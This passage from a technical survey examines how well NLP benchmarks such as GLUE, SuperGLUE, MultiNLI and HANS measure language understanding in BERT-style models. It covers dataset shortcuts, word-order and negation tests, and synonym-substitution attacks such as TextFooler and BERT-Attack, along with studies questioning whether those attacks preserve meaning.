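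Tedeschi and colleagues concluded that the benchmarks did not show whether models or people were better. More recent standards cover details that would make such comparisons easier to judge. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, developers should state how many people took part, their qualifications and how they were recruited. Poor reporting is still common. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes a review that found systematic shortcomings across a large sample of published human baselines.

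These problems affect comparisons between models much less. GPT and BERT answered the same test questions, and an incorrect answer key usually lowers both scores by the same amount. A difference of several points in their averages is good evidence that one model predicts these datasets' labels better. Near the top of the scale, differences of a few tenths of a point may only show which model better reproduces the errors in the answer key.

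A SuperGLUE score above 89.8 shows only that, after fine-tuning, the model matched the official labels slightly more often than small groups of briefly trained workers, who often labeled only a sample of the test. It does not show why the model chose those labels, whether it would choose them again if someone reworded the sentences, or how it would do on text from other sources.

### GLUE in 2025 and 2026

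Developers of the largest models no longer use GLUE to measure progress. *GLUE & SuperGLUE*, a page on the benchmark-tracking site Codesota, describes both as effectively retired since late 2022, when the top SuperGLUE scores levelled off at about 91.3. GLUE's datasets remain useful for comparing much smaller encoders, which still differ by several points after fine-tuning. ModernBERT's developers reported a GLUE average in December 2024, and the 2025 comparison of masked and causal pretraining used GLUE's MultiNLI dataset as one of its main tests. Work on specialised encoders often needs other data, such as the biomedical tasks that Touchent and de la Clergerie used in 2026. GLUE also supplied the original sentences for an adversarial version of itself.

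## Shortcuts in the training data and indifference to word order

A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the label in a dataset but is not a valid reason for it, like the "don't think" rule in SuperGLUE's CB dataset. Training rewards any pattern that predicts the labels, and the same pattern raises the score on a test set collected in the same way. An ordinary test score therefore can't show whether a model uses shortcuts or compares the meanings of two sentences. To find shortcuts, researchers remove part of the input, write examples on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer, or change the input so that the correct answer changes or the question no longer has one.

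### What the hypothesis gives away

An NLI label describes how a hypothesis relates to a premise, so a classifier given only the hypothesis should do no better than guessing. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained such a classifier using only the words and pairs of neighbouring words in each hypothesis. It was right on 67.0% of the SNLI test set and 53.9% of MultiNLI's matched set, compared with 34.3% and 35.4% for always choosing the most common label.

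The clues come from the crowd workers who wrote the hypotheses, because many of them used the same quick tricks for each label. To find the telltale words, Gururangan and colleagues calculated the pointwise mutual information between each word $w$ and label $c$:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(w, c) = \log \frac{p(w, c)}{p(w)\,p(c)}$$

The fraction compares how often the word and label occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated. Suppose a word appears in 2% of hypotheses and a third of all hypotheses are contradictions. If 1.6% of hypotheses are contradictions containing the word, the fraction is 0.016 / (0.02 × 0.333) = 2.4.

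To write entailed hypotheses, workers often made the premise vaguer, replacing "dog" with "animal" or an exact number with "some". For neutral hypotheses they added a detail, such as a purpose or an adjective like "tall". Contradictions often contain "nobody", "no" or "never", and in SNLI also "sleeping", which contradicts almost any activity in a photo caption. The instructions may have encouraged these habits, since they paired a sample premise about two dogs running through a field with the entailed hypothesis "There are animals outdoors." The words "animal" and "outdoors" are among those most strongly associated with entailment in SNLI.

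Gururangan and colleagues then called a test example "easy" if the hypothesis-only classifier got it right and "hard" otherwise. The best of three full NLI models from before BERT scored 93.4% on SNLI's easy examples and 72.7% on its hard ones. The hard examples may also be more difficult for other reasons, so shortcuts may not explain the whole gap. The model still did far better than chance on the hard examples, so it had learned more than these clues. Deleting the easy examples would not remove the shortcuts, because once the contradictions containing "no" were gone, the word would indicate the other two labels instead.

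Datasets in specialist fields have the same weakness. *MedNLI Is Not Immune* (2021) reports that a classifier given only the hypothesis scored 62.6 on clinical inference data, compared with 33.3 for guessing.

Some evidence suggests that BERT does not depend on the hypothesis alone. In *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2020), BERT trained on complete MultiNLI pairs scored 35.5% when the premises were missing at test time, about the same as always choosing the most common label, while one LSTM model scored 45.2%. But BERT was never trained on empty premises and may have given most of these inputs the same label. It could still use a word like "never" as a clue when a premise is present.

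### HANS and the overlap rule

Other shortcuts involve both sentences. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that NLI models predict entailment whenever the hypothesis reuses the premise's words. They built a test set called HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) to test for three versions of this rule. The last two columns show how many MultiNLI training pairs support or contradict each version.

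| Rule | The premise entails... | Example where the rule fails | Supporting | Contradicting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | any hypothesis made from its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor." / "The doctor paid the actor." | 2,158 | 261 |
| Subsequence | any unbroken run of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced." / "The actor danced." | 1,274 | 72 |
| Constituent | any complete grammatical unit in it | "If the artist slept, the actor ran." / "The artist slept." | 1,004 | 58 |

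Each rule is a special case of the one above it, so the pairs counted for it are also counted for the rule above. The overlap rule applies to 2,419 training pairs and gives the right answer for 89% of them. The 261 exceptions are weak evidence against the rule. In 133 of them, only the premise contains a negation, as in "I don't care" and "I care", so a model can handle them by learning a second shortcut about negation.

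For each rule, McCoy and colleagues wrote five sentence templates where the rule gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one. They generated 1,000 examples from each template, or 10,000 per rule. They chose words that made every sentence plausible, and used only verbs that occur at least 50 times in MultiNLI in each relevant construction. HANS has two labels, "entailment" and "non-entailment", so random guessing gives 50% accuracy.

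They fine-tuned BERT-base on MultiNLI and compared it with two older networks: ESIM, which uses LSTMs, and SPINN, which combines words according to a grammatical tree.

| Rule | BERT, where the rule is right | BERT, where it is wrong | ESIM, where it is wrong | SPINN, where it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 95% | 16% | 1% | 2% |
| Subsequence | 99% | 4% | 2% | 6% |
| Constituent | 98% | 16% | 1% | 11% |

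BERT's average over the six parts of HANS is about 55%, close to chance, because it predicted entailment for nearly every pair. It scored 0% on pairs that swap subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge", and 39% when the premise joined two nouns with "and". Given "If the doctor resigned, the lawyer danced", it labeled "The doctor resigned" as not entailed about half the time, but never gave that label to "The lawyer danced".

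*UNMASK* (2026) repeats the test with three training runs of BERT and reports average accuracies of 9.5%, 1.4% and 5.3% on the examples where each of the three rules fails, but results on HANS can vary greatly between runs.

People find HANS harder than MultiNLI, but they make different mistakes from the models. Crowd workers averaged 76% on HANS, and three linguists averaged 97%. The crowd workers were about as accurate on entailed pairs (75%) as on non-entailed ones (77%), so they were probably not following the overlap rule. McCoy and colleagues had excluded 105 of 200 workers for errors on simple control questions, so the 76% reflects only the more careful workers.

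### Was the training data at fault?

McCoy and colleagues blamed the data more than the network. Earlier experiments had found that the same pretrained BERT was good at matching verbs to their subjects, so it probably had the information needed to detect a swap. Fine-tuning on MultiNLI, which is much smaller than the pretraining corpus, is unlikely to have erased that information, but MultiNLI rarely required BERT to use it. The network's design has some influence too, since SPINN did better than ESIM on cases where the subsequence and constituent rules fail, although both were trained on the same pairs.

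To test this explanation, McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 new examples built from the HANS templates to MultiNLI's training set, increasing its size by about 8%. BERT then scored 100% on all six parts of HANS, and its accuracy on MultiNLI rose from 84.1% to 84.4%. BERT could clearly learn the distinctions, but it might only have memorised the 30 templates, so they retrained it several times, leaving out six templates each time and testing on those.

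| Template left out of the added data | Trained on MultiNLI only | With the other templates added |
|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped, not entailed | 0% | 100% |
| Relative clause on the subject, not entailed | 1% | 93% |
| Nouns joined by "and", not entailed | 39% | 8% |
| Passive premise, not entailed | 0% | 0% |
| Passive premise, entailed | 100% | 0% |

BERT generalized to some new constructions but not to others. The result in the last row probably reflects a new shortcut. The added data still contained passive premises that did not entail their hypotheses, and BERT seems to have learned to label all passive premises as non-entailing. On a separate set of sentences with comparisons ("more nasty than"), the added data raised accuracy on non-entailed pairs from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones.

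A later experiment suggests that MultiNLI's imbalance is not the whole explanation. In *Are Prompt-based Models Clueless?*, Kavumba, Takahashi and Oda (2022) fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on 16 MultiNLI examples per label, with the task worded as a fill-in-the-blank prompt, a method some researchers had hoped would give models less opportunity to learn shortcuts. The model scored 98.7% on HANS examples where the rules work and 7.4% on those where they fail. The 2,158 pairs that support the overlap rule make up about 0.5% of MultiNLI, so a random 48 examples would probably include none of them. RoBERTa may have learned a weaker link between shared words and entailment from those 48 examples, or pretraining may already have made it likely to treat similar sentences as equivalent.

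### Argument comprehension and a balanced test

Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, studied a result that seemed too good. In the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task, a system gets a claim and a reason and must choose which of two assumptions, called warrants, links them. In one example:

- The claim is "Google is not a harmful monopoly".
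- The reason is "People can choose not to use Google".
- The correct warrant is that other search engines don't redirect to Google.
- The wrong warrant is that they all do.

The task requires world knowledge and has only 1,210 training examples. Yet the best of 20 BERT-large runs scored 77%, close to the 79.8% average for untrained people. The median run scored 71.2%.

Niven and Kao looked for words that give away the answer. For a word $k$, let $\alpha_k$ be the number of examples in which $k$ appears in exactly one of the two warrants, and let $r_k$ be the number of those in which that warrant is correct. With $n$ examples in total,

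$$\text{productivity} = \frac{r_k}{\alpha_k}, \qquad \text{coverage} = \frac{\alpha_k}{n}$$

The strongest single cue is "not", with a productivity of 61% and a coverage of 64%. Choosing the warrant with "not" and guessing when that is impossible would be right about 57% of the time. In the test set its productivity is only 52%, so BERT must also have used other cues. Common words such as "is" and "do" and pairs such as "will not" are also informative.

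Niven and Kao then trained BERT on the warrants alone. The best run still scored 71%, even though there is no argument to complete without a claim or a reason. Adding the reason raised the best score to 75%, and adding the claim instead raised it to 73%. They add these gains of four and two points to the 71% and conclude that cues explain all of BERT's 77%. That calculation is shaky because it uses the best of many runs. The median fell from 67.5% with warrants alone to 57.4% with the reason added.

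The balanced test set is better evidence. The wrong warrant in each example supports the opposite claim, so the set adds a copy of every example with the claim negated and the correct answer switched. For example, if the claim is that Google is a harmful monopoly, the correct warrant, or assumption, is that other search engines redirect to it. A model that relies only on the warrants chooses the same one both times and is right exactly once. BERT's median accuracy fell to 50.5% and its best run to 53.3%.

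Niven and Kao concluded that "BERT has learned nothing about argument comprehension". That is a fair description of these fine-tuned models, but training on the original data did little to make BERT compare the warrant with the claim. The result does not show what BERT could learn from a larger, balanced training set.

Multiple-choice reading datasets have similar weaknesses. In *What does BERT Learn from Multiple-Choice Reading Comprehension Datasets?*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2019) trained BERT on damaged examples and tested it on intact ones. The table shows its accuracy on the middle-school and high-school parts of RACE and on MCScript, which has questions about everyday activities.

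| Training examples | RACE, middle school | RACE, high school | MCScript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 75.6 | 64.7 | 87.7 |
| Passage words shuffled | 63.2 | 56.6 | 86.5 |
| No passage | 48.1 | 51.5 | 76.8 |
| No passage or question | 41.9 | 45.3 | 72.5 |
| Random guessing | 25.0 | 25.0 | 50.0 |

Models trained on the answer options alone beat guessing by about 20 points on each test. GPT's record on RACE is therefore weaker evidence than it first seemed that GPT combines information across sentences. On MCScript, shuffling every training passage lowered the score by only 1.2 points.

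### Shuffled sentences

Shuffling the words of a test sentence usually leaves no clear meaning, so an NLI question about it has no right answer. In *UnNatural Language Inference*, Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021) shuffled both sentences of each test pair 100 times, moving every word to a new position. They considered it reasonable for a model either to treat the sentences as meaningless and always answer "neutral", or to choose labels at random.

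To measure what models actually did, they calculated the share of shufflings $a_i$ of example $i$ that still got the original label $y_i$:

$$a_i = \frac{1}{100}\sum_{j=1}^{100} \mathbf{1}\big[M(\hat p_{ij}, \hat h_{ij}) = y_i\big]$$

$M$ is the model's prediction, $\hat p_{ij}$ and $\hat h_{ij}$ are the shuffled premise and hypothesis, and the bracket equals 1 if the prediction matches and 0 otherwise. The table shows three measures based on $a_i$ for models trained on MultiNLI and tested on its matched development set. DistilBERT is a smaller version of BERT, and InferSent and BiLSTM are older recurrent networks.

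| Model | Accuracy in normal order | Examples with at least one accepted shuffling | Examples with over a third accepted | Average $a_i$ for examples first answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 90.6 | 98.7 | 79.4 | 70.7 |
| DistilBERT | 80.0 | 96.8 | 77.9 | 77.5 |
| InferSent | 65.8 | 90.4 | 71.2 | 84.2 |
| BiLSTM | 66.2 | 92.5 | 71.1 | 80.0 |

The 98.7% means little by itself because, with three labels and 100 attempts, random guessing would almost certainly hit the original label at least once. The 79.4% is more informative, since guessing would pass the one-third mark on about half the examples. The last column is the clearest measure. Guessing would give 33%, and a model that ignores word order completely would give 100%. RoBERTa's 70.7% means it usually kept its answer but was less indifferent to order than the older networks were.

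Sinha and colleagues also asked two NLI experts to label 200 shuffled pairs. One matched the original labels 58% of the time and the other 38%. RoBERTa's score was perfect because the researchers had chosen pairs that it labelled "correctly", so comparing it with the experts exaggerates its advantage. The experts' scores still show how hard it is for people to recover the answer from the shuffled words.

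Training RoBERTa to be uncertain about shuffled pairs cut the share of pairs for which it accepted at least one shuffling from 98.4% to 32.8%, without lowering its accuracy on normal pairs. A model that gave every shuffled pair the same label would also score about a third on this measure. RoBERTa may therefore have learned to recognise shuffled text without using word order any better in normal sentences.

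### Pretraining on shuffled text

If fine-tuned models need so little word order, pretraining might not need it either. *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis* (Sinha, Jia and colleagues, 2021) tested this by pretraining RoBERTa-base on books and Wikipedia with the words of each sentence shuffled, then fine-tuning it on normal text. For comparison, the researchers pretrained one model on words drawn at random according to their frequency, and another on normal text but without position vectors. PAWS is a paraphrase test whose pairs share most of their words, so the answer often depends on word order.

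| Pretraining | MultiNLI | QNLI | SST-2 | RTE | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal text | 86.1 | 92.5 | 93.8 | 73.6 | 94.5 |
| Shuffled sentences | 82.6 | 89.1 | 90.4 | 68.5 | 89.7 |
| Random words | 71.9 | 66.9 | 83.2 | 53.7 | 58.6 |
| Normal text, no position vectors | 63.4 | 77.6 | 83.2 | 54.8 | 57.2 |
| None | 65.7 | 62.2 | 82.0 | 53.0 | 56.6 |

Shuffling lowered accuracy by 3.3 points on average across these and two other tasks. The score on CoLA, the grammar test, fell from 52 to 31, but it varied too much between runs to measure the loss precisely. Most of the benefit of pretraining apparently comes from learning which words occur together in a sentence.

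Some tasks may not need word order, or a model may learn to use it during fine-tuning. The researchers shuffled the fine-tuning data too and found evidence of both. Accuracy hardly changed on QNLI and QQP (the question-equivalence task), but it dropped noticeably on other tasks, especially CoLA, RTE and PAWS.

Shuffled pretraining did much more damage to the model's handling of grammar. In one test, the researchers masked a verb and checked whether the pretrained model gave a higher probability to the form that agreed with the subject. The normal model was right 91% of the time and the one pretrained on shuffled text 59%, compared with 50% for guessing.

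Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022), in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, replied that the shuffled model had learned something about word order. They froze the model and trained a simple classifier to decide from two words' vectors which word came first in a normal sentence. With 10,000 training examples, the classifier was right 72% of the time using the shuffled model's vectors, 80% using the normal model's, and 50% using those of the model without position vectors.

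Some of this information remained because the earlier team had shuffled words before splitting them into subword tokens, so the pieces of a rare word stayed together in the right order. The model could learn from these pieces how neighbouring positions are related. Short sentences also kept some of their original word pairs by chance.

Ravishankar and colleagues then fine-tuned the same models on SuperGLUE tasks and on WinoGrande, a large set of pronoun problems.

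| Pretraining | COPA | BoolQ | WiC | WSC | ReCoRD (F1) | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal text | 61.6 | 77.6 | 67.4 | 73.5 | 73.5 | 62.9 |
| Shuffled sentences | 59.7 | 72.4 | 63.0 | 62.9 | 61.1 | 55.7 |
| Normal text, no position vectors | 55.6 | 66.0 | 55.4 | 63.1 | 23.8 | 52.7 |

Shuffling lowered scores by 12.4 points on ReCoRD and 10.6 on WSC, far more than the average on the earlier tasks. In a sentence such as "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him", only word order shows who explained the theory to whom. ReCoRD and WinoGrande had also been filtered to remove examples that systems could solve from simple cues. The small losses on GLUE therefore reflect the nature of its tasks as much as the abilities of the models.

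### Missing nouns and newer models

A 2026 study made a similar argument about large language models. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, removed every noun from NLI pairs, which often makes the answer impossible for a person to work out. They compared MultiNLI with ANLI, a dataset whose authors wrote hypotheses specifically to fool strong models. Their measure is the share of above-chance performance that a model keeps:

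$$R = 100 \cdot \frac{s_{\text{changed}} - c}{s_{\text{original}} - c}$$

Here $s$ is accuracy and $c$ is chance, which is 33.3% for three labels. RoBERTa fell from 87.8% to about 73% on MultiNLI, so its $R$ is 72. On ANLI its $R$ is only 24. For seven large language models that answered directly, $R$ ranged from 36 to 70 on MultiNLI and from 14 to 29 on ANLI. An eighth, Grok 4.7, which reasons before answering, had an $R$ of 43 on MultiNLI and 38 on ANLI, but the researchers tested it on only 400 examples per task.

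The models might have memorised MultiNLI from the web. To rule this out, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis built new pairs from Wikipedia text written after September 1, 2026. Some pairs imitated MultiNLI's style, and others avoided its best-known cues. When nouns were removed, all eight models kept more of their performance on the imitations (50% to 75%) than on the pairs that avoided the cues (37% to 57%). When only nouns and verbs remained, which removes cues such as "not" and "never", all seven models tested kept more of their performance on the pairs that avoided the cues.

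This is good evidence that shortcuts in MultiNLI, more than memorisation, explain the high scores on damaged inputs, although the new set is small and in most cases only one volunteer checked each pair. All the models scored 93% to 98% on the pairs without cues when the words were intact, so a model that can use a shortcut does not necessarily need one.

### Negation

Adding "not" can reverse the correct answer, but the standard datasets contain few examples of this. Hossain, Chinnappa and Blanco (2022), in *An Analysis of Negation in Natural Language Understanding Corpora*, examined eight of these datasets and found that negation was rarer than in ordinary English and often irrelevant to the label. Transformers trained on this data did substantially worse on examples with negation, especially when the negation affected the label.

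Hossain and other researchers built harder tests from RTE, SNLI and MultiNLI. According to *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation* (2025), they took 500 pairs from each, added negation to the main verb of the premise, the hypothesis or both, and had people label the new pairs. *Language models are not naysayers* (2023) reports that larger language models of the time did almost no better on most negation tests of this kind, and the largest often did worse.

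Newer models still make such errors. For *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) built 105,048 examples by adding "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means" to existing questions. "What is the capital of Spain?" becomes "What is not the capital of Spain?", and any city except Madrid would be a suitable answer. Eight models repeated their original answer in 37% to 71% of cases, counting only questions they had first answered correctly. The rate was 52% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and 40% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.

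The models repeated an answer more often when they had been more confident in it, so being able to retrieve an answer did not reliably help them exclude it. Yoon and colleagues found a likely reason by changing activity inside four of the models. Negation weakens the parts of the network that retrieve "Madrid" and strengthens a default alternative such as "Paris", but the model still answers "Madrid" if the support for it is strong enough.

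These rates probably overstate the problem in ordinary use, because people rarely ask what is not the capital of Spain, and a model might reasonably take "not" for a mistake. Size did help within one family of models, Google's Gemma 3, which repeated its answer in 61% of cases with 4 billion parameters, 53% with 12 billion and 37% with 27 billion.

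## Word substitutions chosen to change the prediction

In a word-substitution attack, an attacker replaces a few words with near-synonyms to make a model change an answer it should keep. This is the opposite of the error a model makes when it overlooks an added "not" and keeps an answer it should change. In the first tests, BERT was almost as easy to fool as the LSTMs it had replaced. Later studies found that many of the supposed synonyms had altered the meaning, so part of BERT's apparent failure was due to flawed substitutions.

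### How TextFooler works

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, introduced TextFooler, which later studies took as their reference point. They count an altered text $X_{adv}$ as a valid adversarial example of the original $X$ if

$$F(X_{adv}) \neq F(X) \quad \text{and} \quad \mathrm{Sim}(X_{adv}, X) \ge \epsilon$$

Here $F$ gives the model's predicted label, $\mathrm{Sim}$ measures the similarity of the two texts from 0 to 1, and $\epsilon$ is the lowest similarity the attacker will accept. Jin and colleagues also want people to give both texts the same label, find the same meaning in them, and find the altered text natural and grammatical. A program cannot check these requirements directly, so $\mathrm{Sim}$ substitutes for human judgement.

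The attacker needs no access to the model's weights or training data. TextFooler only submits texts and gets back a label with a confidence score. For each text it works as follows:

1. It deletes each word in turn and records how far the score of the correct label $Y$ falls. The importance of word $w$ is $I_w = F_Y(X) - F_Y(X \setminus w)$, where $F_Y$ is that score and $X \setminus w$ is the text without $w$. If the deletion flips the prediction, TextFooler adds the rise in the new label's score. It then drops function words such as "the" and "when".
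2. Starting with the most important word, it collects up to 50 replacements with the most similar static embeddings. Ordinary embeddings often put opposites close together, because "good" and "bad" occur in similar sentences, so TextFooler uses a set that other researchers had adjusted to pull synonyms together and push antonyms apart.
3. It keeps only the candidates with the same part of speech as the original word.
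4. It puts each candidate into the sentence and discards those that lower the sentence's similarity too much. A separate network, the Universal Sentence Encoder, turns both versions into vectors for this comparison.
5. If any remaining candidate flips the prediction, it keeps the one with the highest sentence similarity and stops. Otherwise it keeps the candidate that does most damage to the correct label's score and moves on to the next word.

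One of the film reviews in the experiments reads, "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." If a model gave "negative" a score of 0.95 for the full sentence and 0.70 without "contrived", the importance of "contrived" would be 0.25. In the actual attack, on an LSTM, TextFooler flipped the prediction by changing "contrived situations" to "engineered circumstances" and "totally" to "fully". Although "engineered" is a milder complaint than "contrived", the review is still negative because it calls the characters estranged from reality.

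### BERT beside an LSTM

Jin and colleagues attacked BERT-base and several older networks on up to 1,000 test examples per dataset. The table gives accuracy before and after the attack. The older network in the table is a one-layer bidirectional LSTM with GloVe vectors, except on the two inference datasets, where it is ESIM.

| Dataset | BERT accuracy | LSTM accuracy | Words changed (BERT / LSTM) | Queries per text (BERT / LSTM) |
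|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR, single review sentences | 86.0 to 11.5 | 80.7 to 3.1 | 16.7% / 14.9% | 166 / 126 |
| IMDB, whole reviews | 90.9 to 13.6 | 89.8 to 0.3 | 6.1% / 5.1% | 1,134 / 666 |
| AG's News, topics | 94.2 to 12.5 | 91.3 to 3.8 | 22.0% / 18.6% | 357 / 273 |
| SNLI | 89.4 to 4.0 | 86.5 to 5.1 | 18.5% / 18.1% | 60 / 58 |
| MultiNLI, matched | 85.1 to 9.6 | 77.6 to 7.7 | 15.2% / 14.5% | 78 / 72 |

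BERT was a little harder to fool on reviews and news. On IMDB, TextFooler needed 70% more queries for BERT than for the LSTM and changed more words, and BERT still had 13.6% accuracy after the attack, while the LSTM had almost none. But the protection is small. On MR, the attack overturned 87% of BERT's correct predictions and 96% of the LSTM's, and on SNLI, BERT did slightly worse than ESIM.

Most of the drop in accuracy comes from TextFooler's choice of which words to replace. When Jin and colleagues replaced the same share of words but picked them at random, BERT kept 68.3% accuracy on MR and 80.8% on AG's News. Even this test overstates the effect of arbitrary synonyms, because the attack still chose the most harmful replacement for each random word. After-attack accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how often BERT would misclassify a text because of its writer's ordinary choice of words.

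Most of the altered IMDB reviews fooled only the model they were made for. The LSTM correctly classified 85.1% of the reviews that had fooled BERT, and BERT correctly classified 87.9% of those that had fooled the LSTM. This is some evidence that the reviews still expressed the original opinion, since a real change of opinion should have changed both models' predictions. On SNLI, the corresponding figures were 54.6% for ESIM and 59.3% for BERT. Either the two inference models share weaknesses, or many of the substitutions changed the correct answer.

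### Using BERT to attack BERT

TextFooler draws its replacements from static embeddings, so a word gets the same candidates in every sentence. *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) takes them from a pretrained BERT instead. The attack ranks words by how much the correct label's score falls when each is replaced with a mask token. It then runs BERT on the original sentence, with nothing masked, and takes the most probable words at each position as candidates. Leaving the word visible tends to produce candidates closer to it in meaning. If "cat" were masked in "I like the cat", "dog" would fit equally well.

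| Dataset | Before attack | After TextFooler | After BERT-Attack | Words changed (TextFooler / BERT-Attack) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 90.9 | 13.6 | 11.4 | 6.1% / 4.4% |
| AG's News | 94.2 | 12.5 | 10.6 | 22.0% / 15.4% |
| SNLI, changing the hypothesis | 89.4 | 4.0 | 7.4 | 18.5% / 12.4% |
| MultiNLI, changing the hypothesis | 85.1 | 9.6 | 7.9 | 15.2% / 8.8% |

BERT-Attack succeeded only slightly more often than TextFooler, and it did worse on SNLI. Its clearer advantage was efficiency, as it changed fewer words on every dataset and needed 454 queries per IMDB review, compared with 1,134 for TextFooler. Using a larger model gave little protection, as BERT-large's accuracy on IMDB fell from 98.2% to 12.4% after changes to 2.9% of the words.

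Some of the successful substitutions expose what look like plain errors by the model. Replacing "highly" in "i highly recommend it" with "inordinately" turned a prediction from positive to negative, even though the sentence, while odd, is still a recommendation. Others are less clear. The dataset labels the premise "Some rooms have balconies" as contradicting the hypothesis that all of them do. When BERT-Attack changed "Some" to "Many", BERT switched from contradiction to neutral, which is a defensible answer because "Many" does not strictly rule out "all".

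BERT's vocabulary predictions also include words that fit the sentence but differ in meaning from the original word. Li and colleagues filtered out antonyms for sentiment tasks, but acknowledged that irrelevant words and antonyms could still get through. When they asked three people to label 100 original and 100 altered examples, the accuracy of the majority vote fell from 91% to 85% on IMDB and from 90% to 70% on MultiNLI. The drop on MultiNLI means that a good part of the altered examples would have misled people too.

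### Did the replacements keep the meaning?

Jin and colleagues had tested their own altered sentences on two native speakers, who gave them the same label as the originals 92% of the time on MR and 85% of the time on SNLI. The speakers also rated each altered sentence as similar to its original (1), ambiguous (0.5) or dissimilar (0). Their ratings averaged 0.91 on MR and 0.86 on SNLI.

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, thought the second question was too easy because two passages that differ by a few words look similar even if those words reverse the point. They instead asked whether the changes preserved the passage's meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler's changes averaged 3.28, close to "not sure", and those of an older attack based on a genetic algorithm averaged 2.70. Morris and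 colleagues proposed 4 ("agree") as the minimum for a valid example.

Their samples show why the rating was low. In one positive review, the film's makers "deliver a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride". TextFooler changed what they deliver to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", and BERT was correct to switch its prediction to negative. In half of TextFooler's examples, a grammar checker found more errors in the altered text than in the original. Readers shown a mixture of real and altered MR sentences identified them correctly 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

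Morris and colleagues then kept TextFooler's search and tightened its filters. They raised the minimum similarity between a word and its replacement from 0.5 (0.7 according to Jin and colleagues' paper) to 0.9, set the minimum for whole sentences at 0.98, and rejected any change that the grammar checker flagged. They chose the two similarity thresholds based on human ratings. The table shows the new version's results against BERT.

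| Dataset | Meaning rating, original filters | Meaning rating, strict filters | Attack success, original filters | Attack success, strict filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| MR | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI | not rated | not rated | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MultiNLI | not rated | not rated | 95.1% | 14.8% |

With strict filters on the replacements, the attack's success rate fell from at least 85% to under 15% on every dataset. On MR, that would raise BERT's accuracy under attack from 11.5% to about 77%. Most of the earlier successes therefore relied on replacements that the filters reject.

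The limit on word similarity caused most of the drop in the attack's success. Removing it alone brought success on MR back up to 52.9%, while removing the grammar checker raised it only to 11.6%. But Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, pointed out that people accept some replacements with much lower similarity, which a strict threshold also rejects. The strict attack therefore had fewer good options than a human writer would have, so its success rates are better read as a low estimate of BERT's weakness.

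Hauser and colleagues nevertheless reached a harsher verdict on the attacks. They showed crowd workers individual replacements with a few words of context and asked, on a seven-point scale, whether each one preserved the meaning. Only 24% of TextFooler's replacements scored above 5, which stood for "somewhat agree". The figures were 13% for PWWS, an attack that takes synonyms from the dictionary database WordNet, and 7% for BERT-Attack. An attack usually changes several words, and Hauser and colleagues counted it as valid only if every change was:

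$$P(\text{valid}) \approx \sum_{i=1}^{N} p(i)\, q^{\,i}$$

In this formula, $p(i)$ is the share of successful attacks that change $i$ words, $N$ is the largest number of changes allowed, and $q$ is the share of single replacements that people accept. With $q = 0.24$, an attack that changes one word has a 24% chance of being valid, and one that changes three has a 1.4% chance (0.24³). Averaged over attacks on news and Yelp reviews, about 4% of TextFooler's successful attacks were valid, compared with under 2% of BERT-Attack's and about 1% of a related method's. These figures are the basis for the claim that 96% to 99% of successful attacks do not preserve meaning.

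Hauser and colleagues admit that their calculation wrongly treats the replacements in a text as independent, but they argue that this error favours the attacks. The standard itself is a larger problem, because a sentiment model only has to classify a review as favourable or not, and a word can change the meaning of a sentence without changing that. In an example from the strict attack by Morris and colleagues, BERT's prediction flipped when "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" became "Skip the films and buy...". A strict reader could reject the plural because it refers to something else, but no reader would conclude that the reviewer had changed their mind about the film, so BERT's new prediction is a mistake.

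In natural language inference, an attacker has much less room to change words without changing the correct label. Jin and colleagues note that, given the premise that a kid in a red hat is running, "a kid is running" follows but "a girl is running" does not. "Girl" is a plausible neighbour of "kid" in a table of word vectors, but substituting it changes the correct label from entailment to neutral. The objection that substitutions can change meaning is therefore stronger for the SNLI and MultiNLI results than for those on long reviews.

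### Where the bad synonyms come from

Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, traced the invalid examples to both the lists of candidate words and the filters. They first examined 26,600 replacements that PWWS had made in news items to fool a BERT classifier. WordNet lists separate synonyms for each sense of a word, but PWWS pools them. For example, "urge" is a synonym of "recommend" in "the agent recommends staying at home", but it doesn't fit in "I highly recommend it". Only 20.2% of the replacements were synonyms for the sense used in the sentence. Another 75.4% were synonyms for a different sense, and 3.8% were other forms of the same word, such as a noun in place of a verb.

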